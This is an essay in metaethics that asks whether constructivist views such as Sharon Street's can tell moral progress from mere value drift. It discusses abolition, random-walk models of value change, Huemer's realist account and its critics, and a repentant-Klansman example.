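# Can constructivist metaethics tell moral progress from mere value change?

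## What are constructivism, moral progress and mere value change?

In 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. The Act came into force in 1834, and the forced "apprenticeships" that replaced slavery ended in 1838. A historian can record these events, and the turn in British opinion against slavery, without passing judgment. Someone who calls abolition moral progress also claims that things were morally better after it than before, so that a return to slavery would be a loss and not just another change.

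Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and what could make them correct, has to explain what this added claim means and by what standard a change counts as better. Abolition was an improvement by the standards most people hold today, but it was theft by the standards of many slaveholders. If "progress" means only that later people approve of the outcome, the word adds very little to "change". This problem is hardest for constructivists, who think that moral standards themselves come from human valuing.

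### Constructivism and moral realism

Constructivism is the view that a moral judgment is correct because it survives scrutiny from an evaluative standpoint or results from a suitable procedure. A standpoint is the whole set of value judgments that a person or society uses to assess any one of them.

The American philosopher Sharon Street, whose papers of 2008 and 2010 shaped the current debate, gives a general formula on which a judgment is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of certain further judgments. The formula leaves open which judgments are assessed, what scrutiny they must pass and which further judgments supply the standpoint. Her simplest case, which Harvard University's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) lays out step by step, concerns a traveller who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, when a plane is the only way to do it. Street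 thinks that nobody could make that judgment, recognise in full awareness that a plane is the only way, and also judge that there is no reason at all to board one. So the judgment that the traveller has a reason to board withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments, even if she has never learned that the plane is the only way, because Street counts the facts about means and not only the traveller's beliefs about them. What is correct for a person can therefore differ from what she thinks, which is how Street's view allows for mistakes about value. This is also a large part of the appeal of constructivism, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) lies in the promise of moral truths that do not depend on our actual judgments and yet have authority over us.

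The other half of the definition, about procedures, owes most to the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999, revised edition) distinguishes several ways in which a procedure can relate to a fair result. When people divide a cake, they know beforehand that equal shares are fair, and they can get equal shares by having whoever cuts take the last piece. A criminal trial also has an outside standard, since the accused either committed the crime or did not, but even a well-run trial may convict the wrong person. Gambling has no outside standard. If several people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, even if one player wins everything. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. He adds that the bets must actually have been made, so a thief cannot defend his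 haul by showing that fair bets might have produced it.

Rawls applied this idea to justice. In lectures given in 1980, he argued that there are no facts about what justice requires apart from a procedure of construction, in which free and equal citizens choose principles without knowing who they are or what they care about. T. M. Scanlon later gave a similarly structured account of right and wrong, in which an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject.

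Street calls such views restricted constructivism because they construct one part of morality out of values that they take as given. Rawls does not construct the reasons that free and equal citizens have for seeking fair terms of cooperation, and Scanlon does not construct the reason to live with others on terms they could not reasonably reject. These underlying reasons might even be the sort that realists believe in, and Scanlon appears to think they are, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes. Thoroughgoing constructivism covers every reason for action, and its standpoint consists of all the other judgments about reasons that the agent happens to hold. Guardo accordingly classes it as a subjectivist view in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. The two kinds differ more than Street's single formula suggests. The Harvard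 University handout points out that a restricted constructivist needs the background judgments to be *correct*, whereas a thoroughgoing constructivist can only start from the judgments people have.

Thoroughgoing constructivists disagree about how much scrutiny can achieve. Humean constructivists hold that what is correct depends on the values a person happens to start with, so two people who start with very different values may still differ greatly at the end, without either having made an error. Street accepts the consequence that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people for fun above everything else, would have no reason to stop. Kantian constructivists hold that some moral conclusions follow from the standpoint of any agent. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known defender of this view, argues that even a Caligula is committed to moral reasons, whatever values he started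 with.

Moral realists reject both. They hold that some moral judgments are true independently of what anyone values or would endorse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the dispute through a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Without the gods, the question is whether people value things because those things are valuable, or whether things are valuable because people value them. Constructivists give the second answer, but so do other philosophers who tie value to human responses. A realist can say that slavery was wrong in 1700 regardless of what anyone then thought, and that the abolitionists discovered this. A constructivist can also say that slavery was wrong in 1700, but has to explain from whose standpoint that judgment survives scrutiny. It might be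 the standpoint of slaveholders in 1700, of people today, or of any agent at all, and the choice makes a great deal of difference.

### Moral progress

Discussions of moral progress usually start from the definition Dale Jamieson (2002) gives in *Is There Progress in Morality?*. He holds that moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Federico Bina objects that this is far too vague because it doesn't specify in what way the later state must be better or which acts are right. He has a point, but the vagueness is useful for comparing theories, since a realist and a constructivist can both accept the definition and then disagree about what "better" means. Jamieson himself rejects moral realism and still answers his title's question with a qualified yes, although some realists think that talk of moral progress makes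 sense only if there is a moral reality for beliefs to match. Arruda (2016), in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, argues that constructivists must explain moral progress just as realists must.

Jamieson's definition does not require a ranking of every possible state of the world. A person who knows that a society is better without slavery than with it can justifiably call abolition progress, even with no idea how either state compares with a band of hunter-gatherers. But not every improvement counts as progress. Jamieson imagines a world that is getting very bad very fast, with one slight upturn on the way down that was a necessary condition of the collapse, and he doubts that anyone would call the upturn progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, add that the earlier state must have some causal connection with the later one. In their example, an architect who alters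 a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress in designing the house. This example leaves it unclear whether abolition counts as progress if, as some historians have argued, falling sugar profits did more than conscience to bring it about.

Musschenga and Meynen list several things that can improve, including moral beliefs, the motives and emotions behind conduct, conduct itself, and the institutions that embody a group's morality. They expect progress in any one of these to bring changes in the rest, and Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, likewise treats changes in belief and changes in institutions as deeply intertwined. But institutions and beliefs can change at different rates. When Parliament abolished slavery, it granted £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The law had apparently changed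 more than the belief that one person could be another's property.

The distinction between changes in conduct and changes in moral belief matters for constructivists. Suppose that a society already condemns cruelty to servants and then, over fifty years, stops practising it. Its conduct has come closer to a standard that did not change, and a constructivist can readily call this progress. Musschenga and Meynen describe a comparable case, in which someone tries to show Dutch people that Dutch conduct and institutions now fit Dutch moral beliefs better than they did a century ago. Changes in moral belief are harder to assess, because the beliefs that change are also the standard that was used to judge progress.

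Claims of progress also differ in scope. Abolition was progress in one respect, in certain places. The claim that humanity as a whole has become morally better, all things considered, is much bolder, and Bina reports wide agreement among scholars that such judgments are best avoided because they involve too many variables. Jamieson finds the idea of progress "with respect to a dimension" reasonably clear but is suspicious of talk about higher and lower moralities. Constructivists therefore have somewhat less to prove. A theory that could vindicate the local claim about slavery would provide most of what anyone needs, even if it couldn't establish whether humanity as a whole has morally improved.

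For some decades the most popular picture of moral progress has been the expanding circle, which Peter Singer made famous in 1981. In this picture, people extend their concern from family and tribe to the nation, then to all of humanity, and perhaps to animals. Musschenga and Meynen observe that its great advantage is ease of use, since one only has to check whether the circle has grown. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (*Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, 2026), Rafael Ruiz argues that the picture cannot serve as a complete theory because it conflates which beings count at all (the circle's width) with how much their interests weigh (its depth). He notes that women rarely had no moral standing at all, so much of the progress in their treatment came from giving more weight to people already inside the circle. The same seems partly true of slavery, since some slave codes forbade owners to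 kill their slaves.

The circle also leaves out changes that have little to do with who counts. Societies stopped condemning interracial relationships and homosexuality, and they began to condemn casual sexual harassment. They developed better concepts of consent and built institutions that make decent conduct reliable without requiring heroes. Sometimes a smaller circle is an improvement, as when people give less weight to sacred objects or to the supposed interests of ancestors. A defender could stretch the metaphor to cover all these changes, but Ruiz replies that "expanding the circle" would then be merely another name for moral progress. He draws the pluralist conclusion that inclusion is one important form of progress among several. Buchanan and Powell had already argued in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that there is more than one irreducible type of moral progress, and that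 people who know how fallible they are about morality should be wary of fixing its content once and for all.

Ruiz's argument succeeds against the circle as a complete theory of progress, but it cannot show that the items on his own list are progress. To count the acceptance of homosexuality as progress, one must already judge that the old condemnation was unjust, and a person with the opposite values could draw up the opposite list under the same headings. Pluralism about the kinds of progress does not supply a standard for deciding which changes count as progress.

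### Drift, and two demands on a theory

Mere value change, or drift, is a change in values that can be judged better or worse only by the values held before or after it. Suppose a town prizes hospitality above thrift but, over three generations, comes to prize thrift above hospitality. The grandparents would call the change a decline, and the grandchildren call it an improvement. If there is no further standard to appeal to, the town has drifted. A change can count as drift whatever its cause. Even long and sincere argument might produce drift, if nothing beyond the old and new values supports the result.

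Drift is a change in values, so it contrasts most directly with progress in moral belief. Bina separates progress in morality from change that is merely morally welcome. A vaccine that saves children, for example, makes the world better but may leave everyone's values as they were. Progress can be confused with drift only when people come to care about different things or rank the same things differently.

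A theory of moral progress has to meet two demands. There must be a difference between progress and drift, and we must be able to detect it. Bina asks for much the same when he requires any such theory to supply both a standard for judging change and reliable tools for telling whether a given change meets it. (He also wants a theory of value to justify the standard, and a descriptive account of how moral change happens.)

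It is possible to meet one demand and fail the other. Suppose, as a follower of Kant might propose, that moral progress consisted in people acting more and more from pure motives of duty. There would then be a definite fact about whether a society had progressed. But motives are often opaque even to the people who have them, and Musschenga and Meynen judge it almost impossible in practice to find out. They also complain that the long debate over moral realism has dealt with what would explain moral progress and has produced no tools for recognising it. An opinion poll has the opposite defect. It can measure very precisely how many people approve of a change, but their approval is equally compatible with progress and with mere value change.

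Realists, then, can easily say how moral progress differs from mere value change, but they have a harder time detecting it, since they must explain how anyone gets access to moral facts that do not depend on valuing. Philip Kitcher, who explains ethics by the social problems it solves, hopes to both define and detect progress by looking at how well a moral code solves those problems. Constructivists seem to have the opposite difficulty from realists. They have a way to look for improvement, because people can examine their own values, compare them and test them for coherence. It is less certain that there is any improvement to detect, because the change itself produced the values they are examining.

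## Why might constructivism reduce moral progress to drift?

Because people's values change, a critic can argue that constructivists have no room for progress in moral belief and must call all of it drift. In steps, the argument is:

1. A change is moral progress only if some standard ranks the later state above the earlier one.
2. If constructivism is true, every moral standard comes from a standpoint.
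3. A deep change in values replaces the standpoint, and the old standard goes with it.
4. No standpoint outranks the others.
5. So if constructivism is true, no deep change in values is progress or regress as such.

The words "as such" matter because a constructivist can still call abolition progress by today's values. But if the argument is sound, no further fact makes that verdict more correct than a slaveholder's. The argument also applies only to "deep" change, meaning change in the standpoint itself. If a cook has always cared about pain and stops boiling lobsters alive when she learns that they feel it, she has made progress by her own standard.

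Premise 2 gives premise 4 a good deal of support, even though premise 4 may look like something only a relativist would grant. To rank one standpoint above another we need a standard, and if every moral standard comes from a standpoint, this one does too. We would then be judging the standpoints by a standard that belongs to one of them. The exception would be a standpoint that nobody can leave, because every valuer occupies it whatever else she values.

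Kantian constructivists think that the standpoint of agency is just that, so they reject premise 4. Humean constructivists do not, and they do better to dispute premise 3, because people hardly ever replace all their values at once, and the old values, correctly applied, sometimes support the new ones. Defenders of pure procedural progress (change that counts as progress solely because the right procedure produced it) dispute premise 2, since they take the standard from a procedure. Kitcher also avoids premise 2, by taking the standard from the social problems that moral codes help to solve. Some philosophers dispute even premise 1, which looks like a truism. They would judge the step from one set of values to the next without first ranking the states before and after it, much as a logician judges an inference.

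### Two eras, two practices

An invented example shows how premises 3 and 4 work together. Under practice X, families who control public posts give them to their relatives. Under practice Y, anyone may sit an examination for a post. Suppose everyone agrees that X scores 2 out of 10 for equality and 9 for loyalty, while Y scores 8 and 4. An earlier era gives equality a weight of 0.2 and loyalty a weight of 0.8, and a later era reverses the weights. By the earlier era's weights, X scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6.

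| Practice | Equality | Loyalty | Worth by the earlier weights | Worth by the later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (posts for relatives) | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Y (posts by examination) | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

People in each era rank their own practice first, and neither group has made an arithmetic or factual mistake. The move from X to Y passes the later-standpoint test because the values held after the change support it. It fails the earlier-standpoint test because the values held before the change, correctly applied, do not support it.

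Neither comparing the eras' own scores nor weighting the two values equally gives a neutral way of deciding between them. The earlier era rated its own practice at 7.6 and the later era rates its own at 7.2, but each score uses that era's own weights, so the difference between them is meaningless. Equal weighting gives X 5.5 and Y 6.0, which favors Y, but choosing equal weights is itself a value judgment. Y ranks higher only when equality's weight is above 5/11, or about 0.45, so the result depends on the choice of weights.

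The example also shows a limit to the charge. If a practice Z scored 8 for equality and 9 for loyalty, people in the earlier era would value it at 8.8 and people in the later era at 8.2, so both would welcome it. A critic is therefore wrong to claim that *no* change can count as progress across a shift in values, because some changes give people in both eras more of what they want. This point holds only while people in the two eras care about the same things. If people in the later era came to regard loyalty to relatives as nepotism and gave it a weight of minus 0.2, they would value Z at 4.6, below Y at 5.6. In any case, the most celebrated moral changes were not like Z. Slaveholders, for example, lost a great deal that they valued and complained about the loss.

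### Why an aimless history would look like progress

Because each era prefers its own values, the past can look like a long ascent even if it had no direction. Suppose a society has one value, which people can hold more or less strongly. In each generation the value moves one unit up or down, with equal probability. The ups and downs cancel on average, but the value still tends to move away from its starting point. The squared distance from that point is the sum of the squared steps, which are each 1, and the products of different steps, which average zero because they are as often −1 as +1. After *t* generations the average squared distance is therefore *t*, and the root-mean-square distance is the square root of *t*.

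The same arithmetic works backwards from today. People who measure their ancestors against their own values will find them 5 units away 25 generations back, and 10 units away 100 generations back. History therefore looks to them like steady improvement towards the present, which matches their values exactly, even though coin flips produced every change. An ancestor who could look forward would see a decline of the same size.

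With a single value this pattern holds only on average. There is about an 8 percent chance that the value 100 generations ago was exactly what it is now. But a morality contains many values. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines 26 of them, labelled A to Z, each running from minus 1 to plus 1. If 26 values each took their own independent walk, chance would matter much less. The typical variation in the squared distance would fall from about 140 percent of its average to about 28 percent, and nearly every history would look like an ascent from the vantage point of its last generation. (Since Schwitzgebel's values have upper and lower limits, the distance would eventually level off.)

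Schwitzgebel calls the idea that values shift in this way the Random Walk Theory. People endorse whatever values they happen to hold after so many random steps, and naturally think less of other value systems. His sceptic remarks that if you accept the mainstream views of your own time, it is almost an analytic truth that you will find them more correct than earlier ones. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky reports that readers of his essays on ethics made a similar argument. They told him that future people will judge us harshly, just as we judge the past, and that this reflects random change, not progress.

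This removes one reason for confidence in moral progress, since we would have the same flattering view of the past whether or not our ancestors had made any, but it doesn't prove that values wander at random. Schwitzgebel suggests other evidence we could look for. If cultures tend towards the moral truth, some values should be magnetic. Cultures that hold them should stay close to them, and cultures far from them should move closer over centuries, with setbacks. If the Random Walk Theory is right, no value should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and run in both directions, at least when we compare different cultures.

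Schwitzgebel admits that the survey would be hard to do well and that its results could mislead. An anonymous commenter on his post described a random walk with momentum, in which a value that starts moving in one direction becomes more likely to keep moving that way. This would produce a long trend that looks purposeful even though chance picked its direction at the start. Schwitzgebel agreed, which is why he would rather compare cultures than watch a single one. He also credits Francois Kammerer with the point that history might have an arc for reasons unrelated to morality, for example if capitalist societies came to dominate the others.

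Kammerer's point is the important one for constructivists. Even a perfect survey showing that every culture was moving towards equality would not affect premises 1 to 4. It would show the direction of change, but people who dislike equality could accept all its findings and still call the change a decline.

### Does realism do better?

Realists escape the charge because they accept moral standards that don't depend on anyone's standpoint. In the example, a realist could hold that the correct weights are 0.6 for equality and 0.4 for loyalty, which makes X worth 4.8 and Y worth 6.4. The move from X to Y is then progress, whatever anyone thinks of it. But realism doesn't tell us what the correct weights are. A society of realists whose values had followed the coin would be as pleased with the present as anyone else. Realists need some reason to believe that people detect the moral facts, and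 Michael Huemer, a realist, thinks history is evidence that they do.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, starts from a trend towards what he calls liberalism. By this he means a broad outlook, not a political programme, that recognises the moral equality of persons, promotes respect for individual dignity, and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. As evidence, he cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and the outlawing of slavery in every country. He also notes that no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, while about half are now. Rulers who conquered their neighbours once gained the title "the Great", but would now more likely be reviled as criminals.

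Huemer gives three reasons why the shift toward liberal values is "not a random walk": the changes concern many separate issues yet fit one coherent outlook, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He thinks biological evolution is far too slow to explain them, since the American population did not lose a gene for racism in the 1960s. He also finds an appeal to cultural change unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain why culture changed in this way. In his view, the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually been discovering this.

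He does offer a mechanism. He assumes that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, but that emotion, upbringing and self-interest distort their view. At any time a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and see a little more of the truth, though seldom all of it, because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion somewhat. The next generation of reformers starts from there, and the small changes accumulate over centuries.

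This is also how Huemer answers the objection that moral facts cannot cause anything. He claims that the injustice of slavery made its abolition predictable, not that it caused the abolition. Slavery is seriously unjust, and human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to recognise the injustice in time. People also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. But someone who suspects drift will deny that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Huemer's main support for this claim is that nothing else explains the liberal trend as well, so his case depends on how good the rival explanations are.

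### Explaining the trend without moral facts

Antirealists can explain moral convergence better than Huemer allows. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there has been a general shift in a liberal direction, though he thinks it less robust than Huemer does. He defends antirealism, by which he means any view that denies mind-independent moral truths, including constructivism. Huemer is impressed that so many separate issues and societies moved together, but Hopster replies that they were never separate. Campaigns against racism grew up with campaigns against slavery, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 at the United Nations, after a war whose horrors many of them had shared, rather than arriving at it independently.

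Societies also changed in similar material ways. Many grew richer, healthier and better educated, and people in such conditions plausibly have fewer occasions to fight. Hopster adds that moral norms usually serve a purpose, such as making cooperation possible, so societies with similar problems should often arrive at similar norms. Industry and global trade brought strangers into constant contact, and norms of equal respect may have helped them get along.

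Abolition is a good test case, and Hopster thinks realists explain it less well than their opponents do. If recognizing a moral truth had driven abolition, we would expect it to follow soon after people first saw that slavery was wrong. But people had disputed the morality of slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained momentum. Hopster draws on Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once the market economy offered wage labour as a competitive alternative. Huemer can fairly reply that people may see a moral truth before they have the economic means to act on it, but economic change would then explain much of what he had attributed to moral insight.

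The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Testing Moral Progress*, a blog post replying to Huemer. He reports that one of the two main factors on which national values differ is strongly correlated with national wealth. Richer countries score higher on it, countries' scores rise as they grow richer, and unusual jumps in wealth go with unusual jumps in score. Yet people within a country who hold these values more strongly are no richer than their neighbours. Hanson concludes that rising wealth explains the trend far better than any slow discovery of moral truth. He also doubts that Huemer has even shown convergence, because he sees evidence that opinions have moved but not that they vary less than they once did.

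Hanson has a second objection. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you think better of equality, you already have a reason to think better of it today. An ideally rational learner can therefore never predict which way her opinion will move next, so her opinions over time should follow a random walk. On this view, the steady trend that Huemer offers as a sign of learning is a sign of something else. The objection seems too quick, because the people in Huemer's story are far from ideal. They are biased, they cling to their culture's views, and they correct themselves slowly, which would produce a steady trend. But Hanson's point does undermine the idea that we could identify progress from the shape of history. An ideal learner's opinions tend to get closer to the truth even though their direction is unpredictable, so changes with no clear trend could still reflect learning, while a steady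 trend could be an effect of rising incomes.

Michael Smith argued that moral debate tends to produce agreement and that moral facts best explain why. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that people may come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with rational debate, so a realist needs further evidence that they agreed for the right reasons. Hanno Sauer, who believes firmly in moral progress, also rejects Huemer's explanation of it. In the third part of his book *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that realists cannot account for moral progress.

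The argument so far counts against Huemer, but it does not vindicate constructivism. Every cause that Hopster and Hanson mention could operate just as well if the liberal trend were drift. Trade, conformity and the memory of a terrible war can all spread a value that is no better than the one it replaces. Hopster himself notes in a footnote that antirealists must still say what makes a moral change progressive, and he refers readers to Kitcher for an account.

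Consistency reasoning, the demand that we treat like cases alike, is the one cause on Hopster's list that looks as if it might do more. He borrows an example from Victor Kumar about a dog owner who eats meat. A vegetarian friend asks her how factory farming differs from dog fighting, which she finds abhorrent. If she can't find a relevant difference, she will probably give up factory-farmed meat. But she could restore consistency equally well by ceasing to condemn dog fighting, and Hopster grants that consistency can make people less inclusive as well as more so. Whether she ends up kinder or more callous depends on which of her two judgments she holds more firmly, which is a fact about her starting values. This brings us back to the charge that constructivism reduces moral progress to drift.

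### The contingency of moral change

In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, Olof Leffler (2023) uses the history of moral change to argue against non-naturalist realists such as Huemer, who believe in moral facts that are independent of our minds, cause nothing, and are known through a special rational intuition. The argument follows an earlier one by Street, who held that natural selection shaped our basic evaluative tendencies without steering them towards mind-independent truths. Leffler thinks Street chose the wrong influence, because moral attitudes have changed so much in the last few generations that culture and psychology must explain more of their detail than biology does.

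He calls an influence contingent if it doesn't reliably connect our attitudes with the non-naturalist's moral facts. Group loyalty, fashion and prejudice are obvious candidates, but he also includes much of our reasoning. For example, a convinced egoist who admires costly acts of charity could make her views more coherent by ceasing to admire them. Leffler then presents a dilemma. If the contingent influences on our attitudes are unrelated to these moral facts, they have almost certainly led us into moral error. If they are related, and tend to give us moral knowledge, then a good explanation of moral progress ought to mention the facts and our intuition of them, but Leffler argues that no good explanation will.

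He supports this by holding Huemer's account to the ordinary standards of social science. He compares it with a rival hypothesis, that economic integration leads people in different countries to think better of each other, which makes their countries more peaceful. Researchers can test this hypothesis because it implies that peace should increase where integration does. Huemer does not say when or where anyone will intuit a moral truth, or how an observer could tell a real intuition from a false one. His account also needs facts and faculties that no other science uses. Leffler concludes that we do not have knowledge of the non-naturalist's moral facts, and that non-naturalism is therefore false, because its defenders nearly always say we do.

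The comparison with social science is persuasive, but the dilemma depends heavily on how Leffler defines "contingent". If an influence is contingent only when it fails to connect us reliably with moral truths, Huemer can deny that his reformers' arguments are contingent. He would say that reason has been a reliable influence from the beginning, if a weak one. Leffler must answer that we have no independent evidence of this reliability, which makes his dilemma a more forceful version of the realist's detection problem.

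The argument also applies more narrowly than its conclusion might suggest. It does not apply to realists who think that moral properties are natural ones with effects in the world, so that slavery's badness could help to cause its abolition. Nor does it apply to Kantian constructivists, because they do not separate moral truth from the agents who are meant to know it. Leffler ends by leaving open whether Street's own Humean constructivism survives. He also assumes from the start that some moral progress has happened, which lets him ask which theory explains it best. A critic who thinks that liberalisation was drift will reject that assumption, and the dilemma does not require her to accept it.

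### Is every era equally confident?

The charge, the random walk and the detection problem all rest on an observation about confidence. We are sure that beating children is wrong, but not long ago most parents were just as sure that it was good for children. Had we been born then, we would have agreed with them, so what entitles us to trust our certainty over theirs? Sauer (2025) argues in *Trust the Process*, a paper directed mainly against procedural accounts of progress, that this is an ordinary sceptical argument. If I were a brain in a vat, I would feel just as certain that I had hands, yet few people conclude from this that they don't know whether they have hands.

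Sauer has two more specific replies. He first denies that our position and our ancestors' are symmetrical. Modern physics grew out of earlier beliefs by correcting them, and nobody doubts it because people once believed confidently in the evil eye. He thinks moral change is often similar, because people achieve it from within a society, through struggle and learning. He proposes a test in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, who ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had known both. Sauer's test is which of two practices people prefer once they have tried both. He says he knows of no society that gave up slavery, human sacrifice, witch burning or spousal rape and later wanted it back.

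The claim about slavery is wrong as it stands, because France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon's government restored it in 1802. A deeper difficulty is that after a few generations nobody alive has tried both practices, and the people answering the question have grown up with the new values. Asking which practice they prefer then only repeats the later-standpoint test. Even people who have tried both may be poor judges. Sauer compares a society that has abandoned slavery to a person who has used crystal meth and warns others against it, but some people who have known both sobriety and the drug keep choosing the drug. To set their preference aside, we need some idea of who judges well, and the test cannot supply one.

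Sauer's other reply is stronger. The enslaved people of the old American South did not approve of slavery, and neither did many others who lived there, although people say that "they" approved of it. Sauer finds the same pattern behind foot binding, child labour and human sacrifice. Usually a small elite permitted itself the practice, and a large part of the society never shared its view. The French case, which counts against his first reply, supports this one. Planters and officials wanted slavery back, while formerly enslaved people in Guadeloupe took up arms against its return.

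This bears on premise 3, because the critic speaks as if an era had one standpoint, which a later era replaced. If there were always several, the abolitionists' values did not have to come from outside their era, and a constructivist can say that abolition was an improvement from a standpoint that people held in 1800. She should not claim too much, though, because a person can hate her own enslavement without objecting to slavery as such. Many freed slaves in ancient Rome went on to own slaves. Dissenters also don't all oppose hierarchy, and some people today would welcome a return to older ones. Sauer can side with the enslaved because he says outright that slavery is worse than freedom. A constructivist who sides with them has to explain why we should judge abolition from their standpoint rather than the slaveholders'.

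## Can people whose values have changed say that their old values were mistaken?

A person who has changed her mind is an easier case than a divided society, because she had one standpoint before the change and has one now. Street's Humean constructivism, a theory about individuals, implies that an old value of hers was mistaken if it rested on false beliefs or conflicted with the rest of what she valued at the time. On this view, her other old values were not mistaken, however much she now regrets them.

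### How values give people reasons

In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that most philosophers define constructivism inadequately, by a procedure, and proposes to define it by the practical standpoint instead. She starts from creatures who already value things. On her view, what is valuable for a creature is whatever follows from within its standpoint. Her earlier paper *Constructivism About Reasons* (2008) applied the same idea to reasons for action, in a definition that Guardo quotes.

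A judgment withstands scrutiny if it follows from the person's other judgments together with the facts. But what follows depends on rules, and Street can't take the rules from morality, because she denies that there are any truths about value before someone values something. She could not, for instance, adopt the rule that only kind values give people reasons. As Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Street avoids this problem by claiming that the rules merely describe what valuing is. Breaking them is like having no children, which makes someone a non-parent rather than a bad parent. If the traveller bound for Rome knew that a plane was the only way and saw no reason to board it, Street would say that she had made no judgment about reasons, rather than a bad one. Street also holds that nobody can judge that she has a reason to do something and, at the same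 time, that she has none. These two rules and the facts are most of what Street offers for scrutinizing a judgment.

A single value is enough to make error possible. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Each comes across a poisonous plant. The first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it. If the plant were nourishing, these reasons would be reversed. Because neither organism knows the plant is poisonous, either could be wrong about whether it has a reason to eat it. Neither organism's value is itself correct or incorrect, because neither has a second value to test it against.

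People have many values, so they can go wrong in two ways. They can act on a false factual belief, as the first organism would if it took the plant for food. They can also hold a value that is wrong by the standards of their other values. Street describes a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but also has projects that he badly wants to finish in his seventies. He may be giving his future health less weight than those projects require, and if so, his judgment about the trade-off is wrong by his own standards. Correcting either kind of mistake brings a person closer to what her values already required, so the change passes the earlier-standpoint test without any appeal to her later values.

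Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, widens this range of mistakes. His example is Laura, who orders bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered. She may know this, and disapprove of eating endangered species, but fail to connect the two when she orders. Or she may never have wondered whether ordering tuna was wrong, because her parents always did it. Hopster thinks that even this failure of imagination can be a mistake by her own standards, provided she already valued being the sort of person who questions her habits. Someone who has never cared about questioning his habits doesn't make this mistake when he leaves them unexamined.

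Street holds that a person's reasons depend on values that the person merely happens to have. Both in 2010 and in a 2012 paper, *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, she openly accepts that this is also true when someone's values change during her life. She wrote in 2010 that if "mere causes" radically changed a person's attitudes, that person's reasons would become entirely different too. On this view, when a person's values change deeply, her reasons change with them, whether the change came through argument, falling in love or a blow to the head.

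### Three versions of a repentant Klansman

Gary Jaeger bases an objection on this feature of the theory in *The Wisdom of Hindsight and the Limits of Humean Constructivism* (2015). People often say that they had a reason in the past which they discovered only later, sometimes because they learned a new fact and sometimes because their values changed. When their values changed, Jaeger argues, their earlier outlook cannot have constructed the reason. If nothing else constructs reasons, they had no such reason then, and what they say in hindsight looks false. He adds that treating the later person as a different person from the earlier one would not help Street, because the claim is only that a reason existed at the earlier time. He concludes that, at worst, her theory discounts reasons so central to moral development that it is implausible.

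Hopster restated the objection using the example of a former Ku Klux Klan member, and Greif has since built a new version of it around the same figure, whom he calls Alex. Alex is no longer a racist, and he deeply regrets both his membership and what he did as a member. Greif asks whether Alex can be right to feel this regret. The answer depends on which of three possible descriptions fit Alex when he joined.

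In the first case, Alex had false beliefs. Suppose he joined because he believed a rumour that Black families in his town were planning to burn down white families' houses, and he wanted to keep his children safe. The rumour was false, so his concern for his children never gave him a reason to join. He was wrong in the same way as an organism that mistakes a poisonous plant for food.

In the second case, Alex had his facts right but suppressed some of his values. He cared about equality and kindness but did not apply those values to race. If those values counted decisively against racism even then, he had a conclusive reason not to join, although he did not see it. His later self is right to say that he should have known better.

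In the third case, Alex had no false beliefs about the people he hated and no strong value that conflicted with hating them. He was, as Greif puts it, a racist at heart, and he gave up racism without learning anything relevant about other racial groups. On Street's theory, he had no reason not to join, because none followed from his standpoint.

Only the third version of Alex's case is a problem for Humean constructivism. In the first two, he can condemn his past by standards he held at the time, so his conversion was an improvement from his earlier standpoint. In the third, his old values, correctly applied, supported staying in the Klan. His conversion therefore passes the later-standpoint test but fails the earlier-standpoint test, which is what a critic means by drift.

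But the second version is easy only if the suppressed values clearly prevail, and it is hard to determine from Street's theory when they do. Suppose Alex's loyalty to his race has a strength of 5, and his commitments to equality and kindness have a strength of 3 each. Loyalty wins if he must reason from his single strongest value, but equality and kindness win by 6 to 5 if he may add them together. Street thinks we should begin with our most strongly held judgments because these are more truly ours. Greif replies that this rule isn't part of what it means to value something. Someone who cares more about health than about smoking, but reasons from the value they place on smoking anyway, is still valuing something, if badly. The idea of valuing also doesn't determine how to compare one strong value with several weaker ones.

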